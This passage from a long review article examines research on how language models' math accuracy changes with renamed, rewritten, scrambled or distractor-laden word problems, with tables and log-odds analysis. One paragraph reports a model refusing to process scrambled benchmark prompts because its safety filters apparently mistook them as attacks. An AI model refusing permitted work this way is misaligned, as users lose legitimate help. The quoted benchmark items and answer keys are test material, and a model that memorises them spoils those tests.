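The table gives results for six of the 18 models. "Worst renaming" is the lowest of a model's four scores on renamed problems.

| Model | Originals | Worst renaming | Rewritten | Log-odds lost, renaming | Log-odds lost, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 72.8 | 63.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
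| o3 | 51.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | 38.3 | 29.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.9 | 21.2 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Renaming had little effect on o3, whose score rose by 1.3 points with descriptive names and fell by 4.7 with gibberish. Rewriting lowered its score by 12.9 points, a shift of 0.52, almost exactly the shift in the worked example. On problems o3 solved 98% of the time, the same shift would lower its score by only 1.3 points, and the 4.7-point loss from gibberish names would shrink to 0.4. A researcher who had only the grade-school results might reasonably conclude that neither renaming nor rewriting mattered.

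Hao and colleagues conclude that stronger models have not closed the gap on rewritten problems. On the log-odds scale, the losses are fairly similar across the range of ability. In percentage points, the gap looks larger for strong models than for weak ones, but GPT-4o solved so few of the original problems that its score could hardly have dropped more.

It is less certain how much of the loss comes from fragility, because many of the rewrites are harder. The original buoy problem, for example, has a simple square-root expression as its answer, while the rewrite requires the root of a cubic equation. The researchers had another model compare each original with its rewrite, without telling it which was which. It judged 537 pairs equally difficult and 487 of the rewrites harder. Across all 18 models, the average loss was 3.4 points on the equally difficult pairs and about 10 points on the full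 set, so added difficulty probably explains most of the overall loss. Still, 17 of the 18 models lost some accuracy on the equally difficult pairs, and their average loss was larger than that from any kind of renaming on the same problems.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, did no better. On the 76 problems where it gave a usable answer to both versions, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9%. It went from right to wrong on 24 problems and from wrong to right on six. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the drop is wide, from about 11 to 37 points. The researchers don't report how many of the 76 rewrites were harder than the originals.

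### Scrambled text

Another way to get past the ceiling is to alter the same problems more severely. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, in 13 ways. Some scrambles reverse the letters of every word, weave two problems together letter by letter, or write the text into a grid in a zigzag. Others insert "not not" before adjectives, or swap words for their opposites and supply a list of the swaps. The prompt includes instructions for undoing nearly every type of scramble, and a person with pen and paper could recover every problem exactly.

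This study includes models from 2026. GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped by an average of 3% across the 13 scrambles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to process prompts with scrambled symbols, which Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters wrongly flagged as attacks. Among open reasoning models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53%, although both scored well on the unscrambled problems.

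That last result shows that models that do well on the same standard problems can differ enormously once the text changes. But the losses reflect difficulty with decoding more than with mathematics. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, so undoing a letter-by-letter scramble is much harder for them than for a person. All the models did fairly well when only the words changed. Answers that ran past 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong, which probably hurt Nemotron-7B. It averaged 27,000 tokens on one of the grid scrambles and solved none of the problems.

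GPT-5.4's small drop is better evidence of robustness than a small drop on renamed grade-school problems would be, because the model had to reconstruct each problem before solving it and almost always did both. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less consistent. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the zigzag ran along the rows of the grid and 65% when it ran down the columns.

### Short problems with large swings

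All of this assumes that grade-school problems are easy for the models, but a family of very short puzzles suggests otherwise. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. The answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. Most models of the time rarely got it right. GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never, although the two differed only in the numbers of brothers and sisters, all below eight.

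When asked about each step separately, the models reliably counted Alice's siblings, her sister's brothers and the girls in the family. Adding "Alice is female" to the problem raised the average score, even though the word "she" already made this clear.

An updated version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), covers reasoning models. The original puzzle was well known by then, so the team replaced siblings with friends. Alice has some male and some female friends, everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, and the question is how many female friends one of the male friends has. The table compares average accuracy on six versions of this puzzle with scores on two competition-level tests.

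| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 94.5 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 94.3 | 72.6 | 0.3 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also varied widely across versions of the friends puzzle, which needs only a single addition of small numbers. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, so if easy math were enough to make a model robust, its accuracy should have been especially stable on the puzzle. This seriously weakens the explanation that gaps on GSM8K variants are small simply because the problems are easy.

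It still leaves the log-odds argument intact. That argument depends on how likely the model is to solve a problem, and a problem that DeepSeek-R1 solves 59% of the time isn't easy for that model, even if it looks simple to us. At that success rate, moderate changes in skill should produce large changes in score, but not swings as large as GPT-4's on the sibling puzzle. Going from 95% to 5% would be a shift of 5.9 in log-odds, more than ten times the shift in the worked example, and nothing about the numbers in the puzzle would explain a shift of any size.

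Nezhurina and colleagues ran the models at a low temperature, which may have exaggerated the swings. At low temperature, a model gives much the same response to a prompt every time, so a slight preference for the wrong answer can become a success rate near zero. They report that other settings produced the same main pattern, but acknowledge that the puzzles lack variety. A handful of templates is enough to prove that such failures exist, but not to estimate how common they are.

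o1-preview and o3-mini did much better, averaging above 70% on the friends puzzle and two harder related puzzles, and their scores varied only slightly between versions. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so its results may no longer be typical. Testing newer models on the same puzzles would be less informative, because the puzzles and their answers are now public and may be in the models' training data.

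### Skill or practice

A near-zero gap on grade-school problems has two possible explanations. Robustness may grow with skill, so that a model good enough to solve nearly every problem also stops depending on the wording. Or a model may be robust only on the kinds of problems it was trained on, and developers have trained their models on a great many problems like those in GSM8K.

Nezhurina and colleagues showed that practice alone can close a gap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that almost never solved the sibling puzzle, on examples generated from the puzzle's template. It then solved most versions nearly every time, and did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. By the usual measure, it had become robust to changes in names and numbers, but it still failed on a closely related puzzle that involves both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released shortly after the team published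 the original puzzle, showed the same pattern without any training by the team. They suspect that the puzzle had entered its training data, but they can't confirm it.

Showing a model the original problem and its solution can also cause new errors. When Huang and colleagues included both in the prompt, nearly all models improved on the simple variants. On the hard variants, the example helped with some problems but misled the models on others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. For the larger models, the number of new errors was 18% to 40% of the number they had made without the example.

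But practice on particular templates can't easily explain everything. o1-preview lost nothing on the simple variants of competition problems, and o3 lost little when Putnam problems were rewritten with nonsensical variable names. Both models had plenty of room to show a loss. The large reasoning models also did far better than older models on the friends puzzle, which the team chose because the models were unlikely to have seen it. Long reasoning seems to have made models less sensitive to changes in names and numbers, and saturation probably doesn't fully explain the near-zero gaps on GSM8K variants.

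The evidence for broader robustness is much weaker. When a change to a problem required a new method, reasoning models' accuracy fell about as much as older models' did, measured in log-odds. Some reasoning models also failed on an unfamiliar puzzle that needed one addition. A near-zero gap on GSM-Symbolic is therefore good evidence that a model can handle new names and numbers in familiar kinds of problem, but poor evidence that it can handle problems that only look familiar, or simple problems of a kind it has seldom seen.

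## Whether the irrelevant clauses were irrelevant

Reasoning models' largest losses in 2024 came from clauses meant to be irrelevant. With these clauses added, o1-preview scored 15.3 points lower than on GSM-Symbolic, and o1-mini scored 28.5 points lower. Those losses count as failures of reasoning only if the clauses really were irrelevant. If a clause gives a careful reader a fair reason to change the calculation, a different answer may be reasonable. Apple did not release GSM-NoOp with its other problem sets, and the paper includes only three of the problems: the kiwi problem and two that o1-preview got wrong.

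### Inflation and donated bread

In one of the two, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper for $19. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The purchases come to $162 + $110 + $19 = $291. o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues object that the prices in the question are clearly current, so last year's prices don't matter.

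A careful reader might hesitate over this clause, because "assuming" in a math problem usually introduces something the solver needs, but o1-preview's answer of $261.90 is wrong on any sensible reading. A reader who mistook the listed prices for last year's would have to raise them, which gives about $323. o1-preview instead lowered them, labeled the reduced figures as last year's prices, and presented their sum as what Liam should pay now.

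The other problem is less clear-cut. A café sells sourdough at $9 a loaf and muffins at $3 each, and customers buy ten of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if they plan to donate three loaves and two muffins. Ten loaves cost $90 and ten muffins cost $30, so the intended answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and calculated 7 × $9 − 8 × $3 = $39.

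Taken literally, the question has one answer, $60, because giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. But the donation is in an "if" clause, and people who ask "how much more, if ...?" normally expect the condition to make a difference. One of the two printed responses explicitly calculates the effective cost of the items the buyers keep, which would be a sensible question, though it isn't the one in the text. I think $39 is therefore a defensible guess at what the badly worded question means, but I can't defend $261.90 as an answer to anything Liam might want to know.

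### The 2026 replication

Three examples can't show how many of Apple's clauses were open to a second reading. A 2026 replication tried to estimate the effect of such clauses by writing and auditing new ones. Benjamin Sturgeon published the audited problems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

The replication team took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each of the 100 templates. Because GSM-NoOp was not available, they showed Claude Opus 4.6 the three printed examples and asked it to add to each problem one numerical statement that would look plausible without changing the answer. Dropping malformed output left 945 problems. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on these, using the same eight worked examples as the 2024 tests, and took the last number in each response as the answer.

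Across all 945 problems, accuracy fell about as far as it had in 2024, when GPT-4o lost 31.8 points. The team then had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each label every clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

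The team concluded that the models had reasonably treated the added information as something that might matter, and had ignored it when it plainly didn't, so they had not failed to reason. On this view, the 2024 result provides little evidence about current models, and perhaps little about reasoning at all.

The replication did not include o1-preview or o1-mini, so it can't show why those two models lost accuracy. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 can both reason at length before answering, but the team doesn't say whether it turned that mode on.

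The table gives examples of clauses that GPT-5.5 kept and rejected.

| Added clause | GPT-5.5's decision | Could it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of 50 or more anchors get 15% off | Kept | No, the order is too small |
| Luis took three unpaid days off in February | Kept | No, the question is about a later period |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | Kept | No, the number of children stays the same |
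| A review found that three of Qasim's baskets were worth two points, not three | Rejected | Yes, it probably takes three points off his total |
| The items were on sale for €12 each last month | Rejected | Only if the reader uses an old price |
| The same bags held 8 kg each last season | Rejected | Only if the reader uses an old weight |

The clause about Qasim clearly changes the score, so a model that subtracts three points is right and the answer key is wrong. A test full of such clauses would penalize good reasoning, so the audit was right to remove them.

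Rejecting the clauses about the sale price and the bag weight is harder to justify. Both describe the past, as does the clause about Luis, which GPT-5.5 kept for that reason. The auditor worried that a reader given two prices might think either one valid, but someone buying today pays today's price, and most careful readers would see that. Apple's inflation clause is also about old prices, so the auditor might well have rejected it too, which would have excluded a clear mistake by o1-preview.

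### How much the audit proves

A sample of 117 problems is too small to rule out a small drop. Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems without the clauses and 93% of the 117 with them. The standard error of the second score is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 117), or 2.4 points. Even if we treat the first score as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point drop runs from −2.6 to 6.6 points. A measured drop of zero would be compatible with a true drop of almost 4 points. Comparing each problem with its own original could narrow these intervals, while problems that share a template could widen them.

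So the replication can't establish that the gap is zero, but it rules out a gap near the 32 points GPT-4o lost in 2024, at least for clauses that pass the audit.

The two auditors also disagreed a good deal. Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The team reports their agreement as a kappa of 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

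kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If we count only whether each auditor kept or rejected a clause, chance agreement is 0.124 × 0.36 + 0.876 × 0.64 = 0.605. A kappa of 0.32 then means that the auditors agreed on about 73% of the clauses. That sounds poor, but most of the disagreement comes from GPT-5.5's stricter standard. Even if Opus had kept every clause that GPT-5.5 kept, kappa would have reached only 0.40. On these figures, Opus kept roughly 100 of GPT-5.5's 117 clauses and about 240 others. (The calculation would change if the team computed kappa from all three labels.)

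Those 240 or so extra clauses strengthen the team's case. Opus's selection contains about 340 problems, nearly three times as many as GPT-5.5's, and the models' drops on it were also indistinguishable from zero. So the conclusion doesn't depend on one auditor's judgment or on a single small sample. With 340 problems, the interval around a 2-point drop would run from about −0.7 to 4.7 points.

Nearly all the lost accuracy therefore came from problems with clauses that Opus rejected. If GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by about 32 points on the full set and by almost nothing on Opus's selection, it must have dropped by about 50 points on the other 600 or so problems. It is still unclear what the clauses in those problems have in common.

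The rejected clauses may really have been ambiguous or relevant, as the team believes. But the team rejected clauses that a reasonable solver might use in the calculation, and a language model probably judges this partly by whether it would tend to use them itself. An auditor that shares the solvers' weaknesses would reject the clauses that mislead them and keep the easy ones. The drop would then disappear after the audit even if every clause had been irrelevant. Xu and colleagues' GPT-4o filter in *RE-IMAGINE* raised a similar problem.

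Agreement between the auditors only partly answers this objection. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 come from different companies, so they are unlikely to share every quirk, but they may well share habits that most language models learn from similar text. Opus also judged clauses it had written and was one of the models under test. People who labeled the clauses without seeing any model's answers would provide a more independent check. The GSM-Plus annotators, who checked whether distractors changed the answer, passed 88.25% of them. That standard is easier to meet than GPT-5.5's, but the contrast with 12.4% suggests that the pass rate depends heavily on the question the auditor has to answer.

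It is also uncertain how closely the team's clauses resemble Apple's. The team argues that their clauses must have been much like the originals because they caused almost the same drop. But a 32-point drop could come from a few clauses that mislead a model every time or from many that mislead it occasionally. Without GSM-NoOp itself, we can't tell what share of Apple's clauses would have passed the same audit.

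### Why good distractors are hard to write

The replication team had asked Opus for unambiguous clauses, but by GPT-5.5's standard almost nine in ten were ambiguous. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the task. A clause is easy to ignore unless it seems relevant to the question, but a clause that seems relevant may actually be relevant.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this with repeated checks in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, add a distracting condition to a GSM8K problem, then check in four further steps whether the condition introduced a new quantity, made the problem harder, fitted the story, and was free of faults such as an unclear pronoun. A condition that failed went back for revision with an explanation.

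Some of the rejected conditions show how easily an addition can change a problem's answer or contradict its facts. Betty is saving for a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice that, so she needs $5 more. The model added that her grandparents later gave her another $2 for good grades, which lowers the answer to $3. In another problem, Frank has sold 27 cars, and the model added that he earns a bonus point for every two cars and has 12 points. The answer stays the same, but 12 points would mean he had sold 24 or 25 cars, not 27.

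The checker wasn't reliable either. In a problem about lottery tickets, the added condition is a 10% service fee, but the checker's printed explanation is about a three-digit serial number that appears nowhere in the problem. Either the model made up the serial number or the team printed the explanation for a different version of the problem.

The most clearly irrelevant distractors in the paper describe a rule that doesn't apply or a quantity the question doesn't ask about. In one problem, Tina would lose $2 for any shift under four hours, but she works ten hours a day. The anchor discount in the replication works the same way. A reader can prove that such a clause has no effect, but can't do so for a vague remark about size or quality.

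Llama2-7B's accuracy fell by 21.8 points on the finished set, from 62.0% to 40.2%, but by only about 6 points on two other altered sets. Yang and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign of higher quality. This inference is risky because conditions that change the answer unnoticed would also produce a large drop, and the team reports no human check of the finished problems. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) avoids this difficulty by generating each problem from a graph of its quantities, which makes the distractors irrelevant by construction.

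### The argument from conversation

The defense of the models rests on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that, in ordinary conversation, listeners assume a speaker says what is relevant and no more than they need. If a friend asks how many kiwis you have and mentions that five are small, you wonder why the size matters and may guess that your friend wants only the good ones.

School problems strengthen this expectation, because their writers seldom include a number for no reason. A solver who has seen thousands of them can reasonably expect a new number to belong in the calculation. When the text is ambiguous, using the number may be the best guess at what the questioner wants. The replication team makes this argument about a problem involving apricots, asking why anyone would mention that a few are unusually small unless the solver should leave them out.

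Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* that people write mathematics for other people, so its wording carries information beyond the equations. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote word problems for pairs of equations that differed only in the order of their parts, then tried to recover the equation behind each problem. It recovered the original order 52% of the time and the reversed order only 0.2% of the time, so the word problems had preserved the order even though it makes no mathematical difference. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that some of what researchers call brittleness, including sensitivity to extraneous information, may be a feature of treating wording as informative. They published a month before the GSM-Symbolic paper and did not test distractors, so their experiment supports the claim about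 wording more than the suggestion about brittleness.

The kiwi problem is the best counterexample. It asks how many kiwis Oliver has, which includes the small ones. Readers look for a use for the remark about size because they expect it to be relevant, but they still have to check whether that use fits the question. The answer 185 is right only if small kiwis don't count, and the problem doesn't say that. If we could add such conditions, almost any wrong answer would become right, since we can always imagine a questioner who wanted something else.

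Other evidence on the conversational account is mixed. If models assume that everything in a question matters, telling them they can ignore irrelevant information should help, and it did in the 2023 tests by Shi and colleagues. But the assumption should also fade after eight worked examples that each ignore a superfluous remark, and in 2024 those examples gave no real help to the models tested. None of those models was a reasoning model.

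The clauses that survived the audit are evidence against a cruder explanation, that models use every number they see. "Four of the boys" contains a number, and the anchor clause contains a discount, which the 2024 models often turned into a multiplication, but the three models in the replication ignored nearly all such clauses. They evidently take a clause's meaning into account, although a model could do that and still be too ready to find a use for the clause.

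Scoring makes the problem worse. If a question could mean two things, a helpful answer gives the result for the more likely reading and mentions the other. A grader that takes the last number in the response would read "190, or 185 without the small ones" as 185 and mark it wrong.

### How people handle superfluous information

Children make similar mistakes. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems difficult, reports that extra information lowers pupils' accuracy because they believe a solution should use all the numbers. Psychological studies cited by Shi and colleagues found that extra information can affect some adults too. Its placement may also matter. In *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, a study of 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of difficulties in mathematics, placement affected performance even after the analysis controlled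 for skills such as arithmetic and language comprehension. Apple's inflation and donation clauses both appear inside the question, where a condition would normally go.

The effect varies in size and can be small. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, gave 444 Dutch pupils problems with and without an irrelevant number. In one problem, 684 contestants enter a cycling race and 248 drop out. The altered version adds that the contestants come from 10 countries. The table shows the percentage of problems pupils solved.

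| Grade | One step | One step, irrelevant number | Two steps | Two steps, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| 6 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 58.1 |
| All | 48.8 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 32.2 |

Pupils in every grade did slightly worse with the extra number, but the overall effect was not significant. The statistical test could easily have missed a real loss of 3 or 4 points. In a similar analysis of the standard problems alone, even the 13-point difference between one-step and two-step problems was not significant (p = 0.081).

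Since the pupils started from much lower scores than the models, log-odds give a fairer comparison. The irrelevant number lowered the pupils' overall log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.15. The clauses in GSM-NoOp lowered o1-preview's by 1.3 and GPT-4o's by 2.4. This doesn't show that children reason better than o1-preview, because "from 10 countries" is far less tempting to use in the calculation than a planned donation or a change in prices. Hickendorff also suggests that Dutch math lessons, which rely heavily on realistic situations, may have prepared the pupils for superfluous details.

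Adults do better still on simple problems. In *When Does the Story Matter?*, Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues (2021) tested 359 Canadian undergraduates on problems that required a single multiplication. In one, a wristwatch model paints the nails on five fingers, then works at two photoshoots of three hours each. The irrelevant five was a deliberate trap, since it is also the sum of 2 and 3. Students made errors on 5.4% of problems with such a number and on 4.6% when a word like "some" replaced it. The 0.8-point difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and a second analysis gave more support to no effect than to a real one. The researchers had excluded students who solved fewer than half the problems, so the error rates describe the more capable or careful students.

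People, like models, may still rely on the conventions of school problems. In an example that Hickendorff cites, Brian lives 17 km from school and Sylvia lives 8 km from it, and pupils are asked how far apart they live. Experienced pupils tend to subtract and answer 9 km, although the two could live on opposite sides of the school, 25 km apart. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review of 213 studies, found that the most popular problem sets consist mainly of problems that don't require thinking about the real situation. It also reports that recent models, including o3 and GPT-5, solve these problems almost perfectly, and argues that the models have learned a superficial method.

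There seems to be no published test of people on GSM-NoOp or on clauses as tempting as its three printed examples. The undergraduates' results suggest that adults easily ignore a stray number in the background of a story, but they aren't evidence that adults would ignore a donation attached to the question. If most adults subtracted the five small kiwis, 185 would still be wrong, but giving that answer would no longer be good evidence of an inability to reason.

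## Irrelevant-clause tests since 2025

The 2026 audit did not establish how well reasoning models ignore clearly irrelevant added material. In newer tests on English problems, large reasoning models lost one to five points when a single irrelevant sentence was added, while some small ones lost more than ten. There seem to be no published scores for o3, the full DeepSeek-R1 or any newer model reasoning at length on an English set built like GSM-NoOp, so the evidence comes from other kinds of added sentence, and partly from other languages.

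### Sentences borrowed from other problems

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted sentences at random positions in GSM8K problems. Some were general statements without numbers, written with help from GPT-4. Others contained numbers and came from unrelated GSM8K problems. The team added at least one sentence to each problem and at most twice as many as it already had. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

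| Model | Original | One sentence, no number | One sentence with a number | Largest dose, no numbers | Largest dose, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 88.9 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
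| Llama3-8b-instruct | 70.0 | 68.8 | 61.6 | 66.3 | 48.3 |

Adding one irrelevant sentence containing a number lowered o3's GSM8K score by 1.7 points, or 22 of the 1,319 problems, which is a larger drop than chance would easily produce. The paper's abstract reports a larger drop, 3% to 10%, for the most advanced commercial models, but that range combines two tests and reflects the largest amount of irrelevant text added. The four commercial models lost 3.1 to 4.1 points on GSM8K and 5.3 to 10 points on the much harder AIME problems from 2025.

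Sun and colleagues conclude that models are especially sensitive to numbers. Sentences with numbers hurt performance far more than sentences without them, but they came from other word problems and so read like part of the story, unlike the general facts used as the sentences without numbers. A cleaner test would use the same sentence with and without its number, as Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues did with undergraduates.

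The team doesn't report checking whether the borrowed sentences changed the answers, and some may have. In one problem, Toula buys pastries and the question is "How much was the total cost?" The inserted sentence gives the cost of planting a tree as $90. Qwen2.5-Math-7B added the $90, which is wrong by the answer key but not unreasonable. In another, Rosie runs at 10 miles per hour for three hours, and "after that, she runs 5 miles per hour". The team inserted a sentence about Jennie helping at her mom's office between those two statements. "She" now seems to mean Jennie, and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out how far Jennie could run.

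The paper's appendix includes one failure of this kind for each of the four commercial models, and none of the four involved using an irrelevant number in the calculation. o3 failed on a problem about Gene, who has taken four vacations a year since he was 23 and is now 34. It counted 12 years instead of 11, an error unrelated to the inserted sentence about something ringing. Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored relevant information in a problem where Carla's download stops 40% of the way through and has to start again. It dismissed the failed first attempt as a distraction, along with an inserted sentence about traffic, and answered 100 minutes instead of 160.

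DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's written reasoning, used the irrelevant material. One problem asks how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs two of blue and half as much white, and the correct answer is three. After the researchers added that each teacher has two lessons a day, the model calculated the fiber used per teacher, invented a total of ten teachers, and answered 40.

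### Problems with the question removed

Sun and colleagues also deleted the last sentence of each GSM8K problem, which normally contains the question. The models still gave the original answer 20% to 37% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 36.6%, and o3's was 35.2%. The team suspects memorization, partly because the models' solution steps matched those they gave for the full problems.

Contamination could produce this result, since a model that has seen a problem in training may be able to supply the missing question. But many of the questions are also easy to guess from the rest of the problem. Without its question, the problem about Janet's ducks still says how many eggs they lay, how many she uses and what she charges for the rest, so her daily income is the natural thing to calculate. Another problem says that James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, which leaves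 little to calculate except the total distance he runs each week.

The scores fit rather well with the models guessing the missing question. For each of the 13 models, the score without the question is 30% to 40% of the score with it, whether the model solved 64% of the full problems or 97%. We would expect this if roughly a third of the questions were obvious from the rest of the text and each model solved those problems at about its usual rate. If memorization were the main cause, the proportion should probably vary more, because models differ in how much of GSM8K they have memorized. Deleting the questions from newly written problems, like those of Zhang and colleagues, would help to settle the matter, because a model that still gave the intended answer a third of the time could not be remembering it.

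### Names, numbers and irrelevant sentences in nine languages

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an irrelevant sentence from the effects of new names and numbers. They made templates from 248 problems in MGSM, the multilingual set drawn from GSM8K, and produced five versions of each in nine languages. Every kind of variant exists with and without an irrelevant sentence. As in the method of Shi and colleagues, the sentence relates to the story and uses a name from it. In the duck problem, for example, Janet's uncle brings her 41 apples a week. Native speakers reviewed the translated templates, and a program checked that the names and numbers to be replaced matched the English version.

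The paper's discussion reports drops of 1.8 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 4.0 for GPT-OSS 120B and 4.7 for DeepSeek V3. These are averages over all nine languages and compare the original problems with versions that have both new names and an irrelevant sentence. In English, adding the irrelevant sentence to problems that already had new names lowered the three models' scores by 0.1, 2.3 and 2.3 points, respectively.

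The next table isolates the effect of the irrelevant sentence in problems with new numbers. The low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, are Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. GPT-OSS 20B and 120B are open reasoning models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 is larger than both but was not specially trained for long reasoning.

| Model | English, new numbers | English, new numbers and sentence | Loss in English (points) | Average loss in low-resource languages (points) |
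|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 94.4 | 93.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.5 | 92.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.9 | 80.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 |

The team turned long reasoning off wherever it could and otherwise used the lowest setting, so the four reasoning models in the table did little of the long reasoning they were trained to do. Oddly, the irrelevant sentence lowered GPT-5's accuracy in English but not in the low-resource languages, and the team offers no explanation for this.

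The losses seem to be larger in low-resource languages mainly because the starting scores are lower there. DeepSeek V3 lost almost twice as many points in those languages as in English, but its log-odds fell by less, about 0.24 compared with 0.38 in English. GPT-OSS 20B shows the same pattern, with a drop of 0.41 in the low-resource languages and 0.66 in English. Measured in log-odds, the added sentence was on average no more distracting to these two models in the low-resource languages than in English, although DeepSeek V3 lost 0.45 in Twi, more than it did in English.

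For several models, changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than adding the irrelevant sentence did. In English, new numbers cut Gemini 2.5 Flash from 96.8% to 83.1% and GPT-4.1 from 96.4% to 81.5%, far more than most recent models have lost on GSM-Symbolic. Faulty templates can't be the main cause, since Gemini 3.0 Pro still solved 94.4% of the same problems. The team used GPT-5.4 to classify Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors in English, and it found arithmetic errors in 14.8% of answers and logical errors in 4.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with its long reasoning turned off, so its lower accuracy may simply reflect calculation slips.

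Eight ordinary worked examples raised GPT-OSS 20B's English score from 80.6% to 86.8% on problems with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, and from 88.9% to 91.1% on problems with only new numbers. This roughly halved the loss caused by the irrelevant sentence, from 8.3 points to 4.3. Examples that contained irrelevant sentences worked about as well.

### Three kinds of distractor in Bengali

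Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, built DistractMath-BN from two sets of Bengali problems, 250 from MGSM and 1,000 from a similar set called MSVAMP. They had a language model write three altered versions of each problem, one for each kind of distractor:

- a related-entity distractor gives a quantity of the same thing but attaches it to someone or something else;
- an orthogonal-attribute distractor gives a different property of the things in the problem, such as their weight or price;
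- a null-effect distractor describes an event that someone planned, canceled or reversed.

The altered problems contain 2.7 distractors on average, more than in most such tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The Qwen3 models are reasoning models and Gemma 3 12B is not.

| Model | MGSM | MGSM with distractors | MSVAMP | MSVAMP with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82.8 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 63.1 |
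| Qwen3-8B | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |

The reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. Most of the other models lost more, and Qwen2.5-3B lost the most, 40.7 points. But the reasoning models' advantage nearly disappears when the losses are measured in log-odds. Qwen3-8B lost 1.1 on MGSM and 0.8 on MSVAMP, while Gemma 3 12B lost 1.0 on both.

Qwen3-8B also produced about five times as much text as the standard models, averaging 3,128 tokens per problem compared with roughly 600. Distractors nearly doubled the length of its responses. The team stopped the reasoning models at 7,168 tokens, so some failures may be unfinished answers. In one printed example, the model reached this limit on a problem about Pancho's daily walks. The added facts were walking times, but most of the response dealt with a contradiction in the Bengali wording of the original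 problem about how far he walks on weekends.

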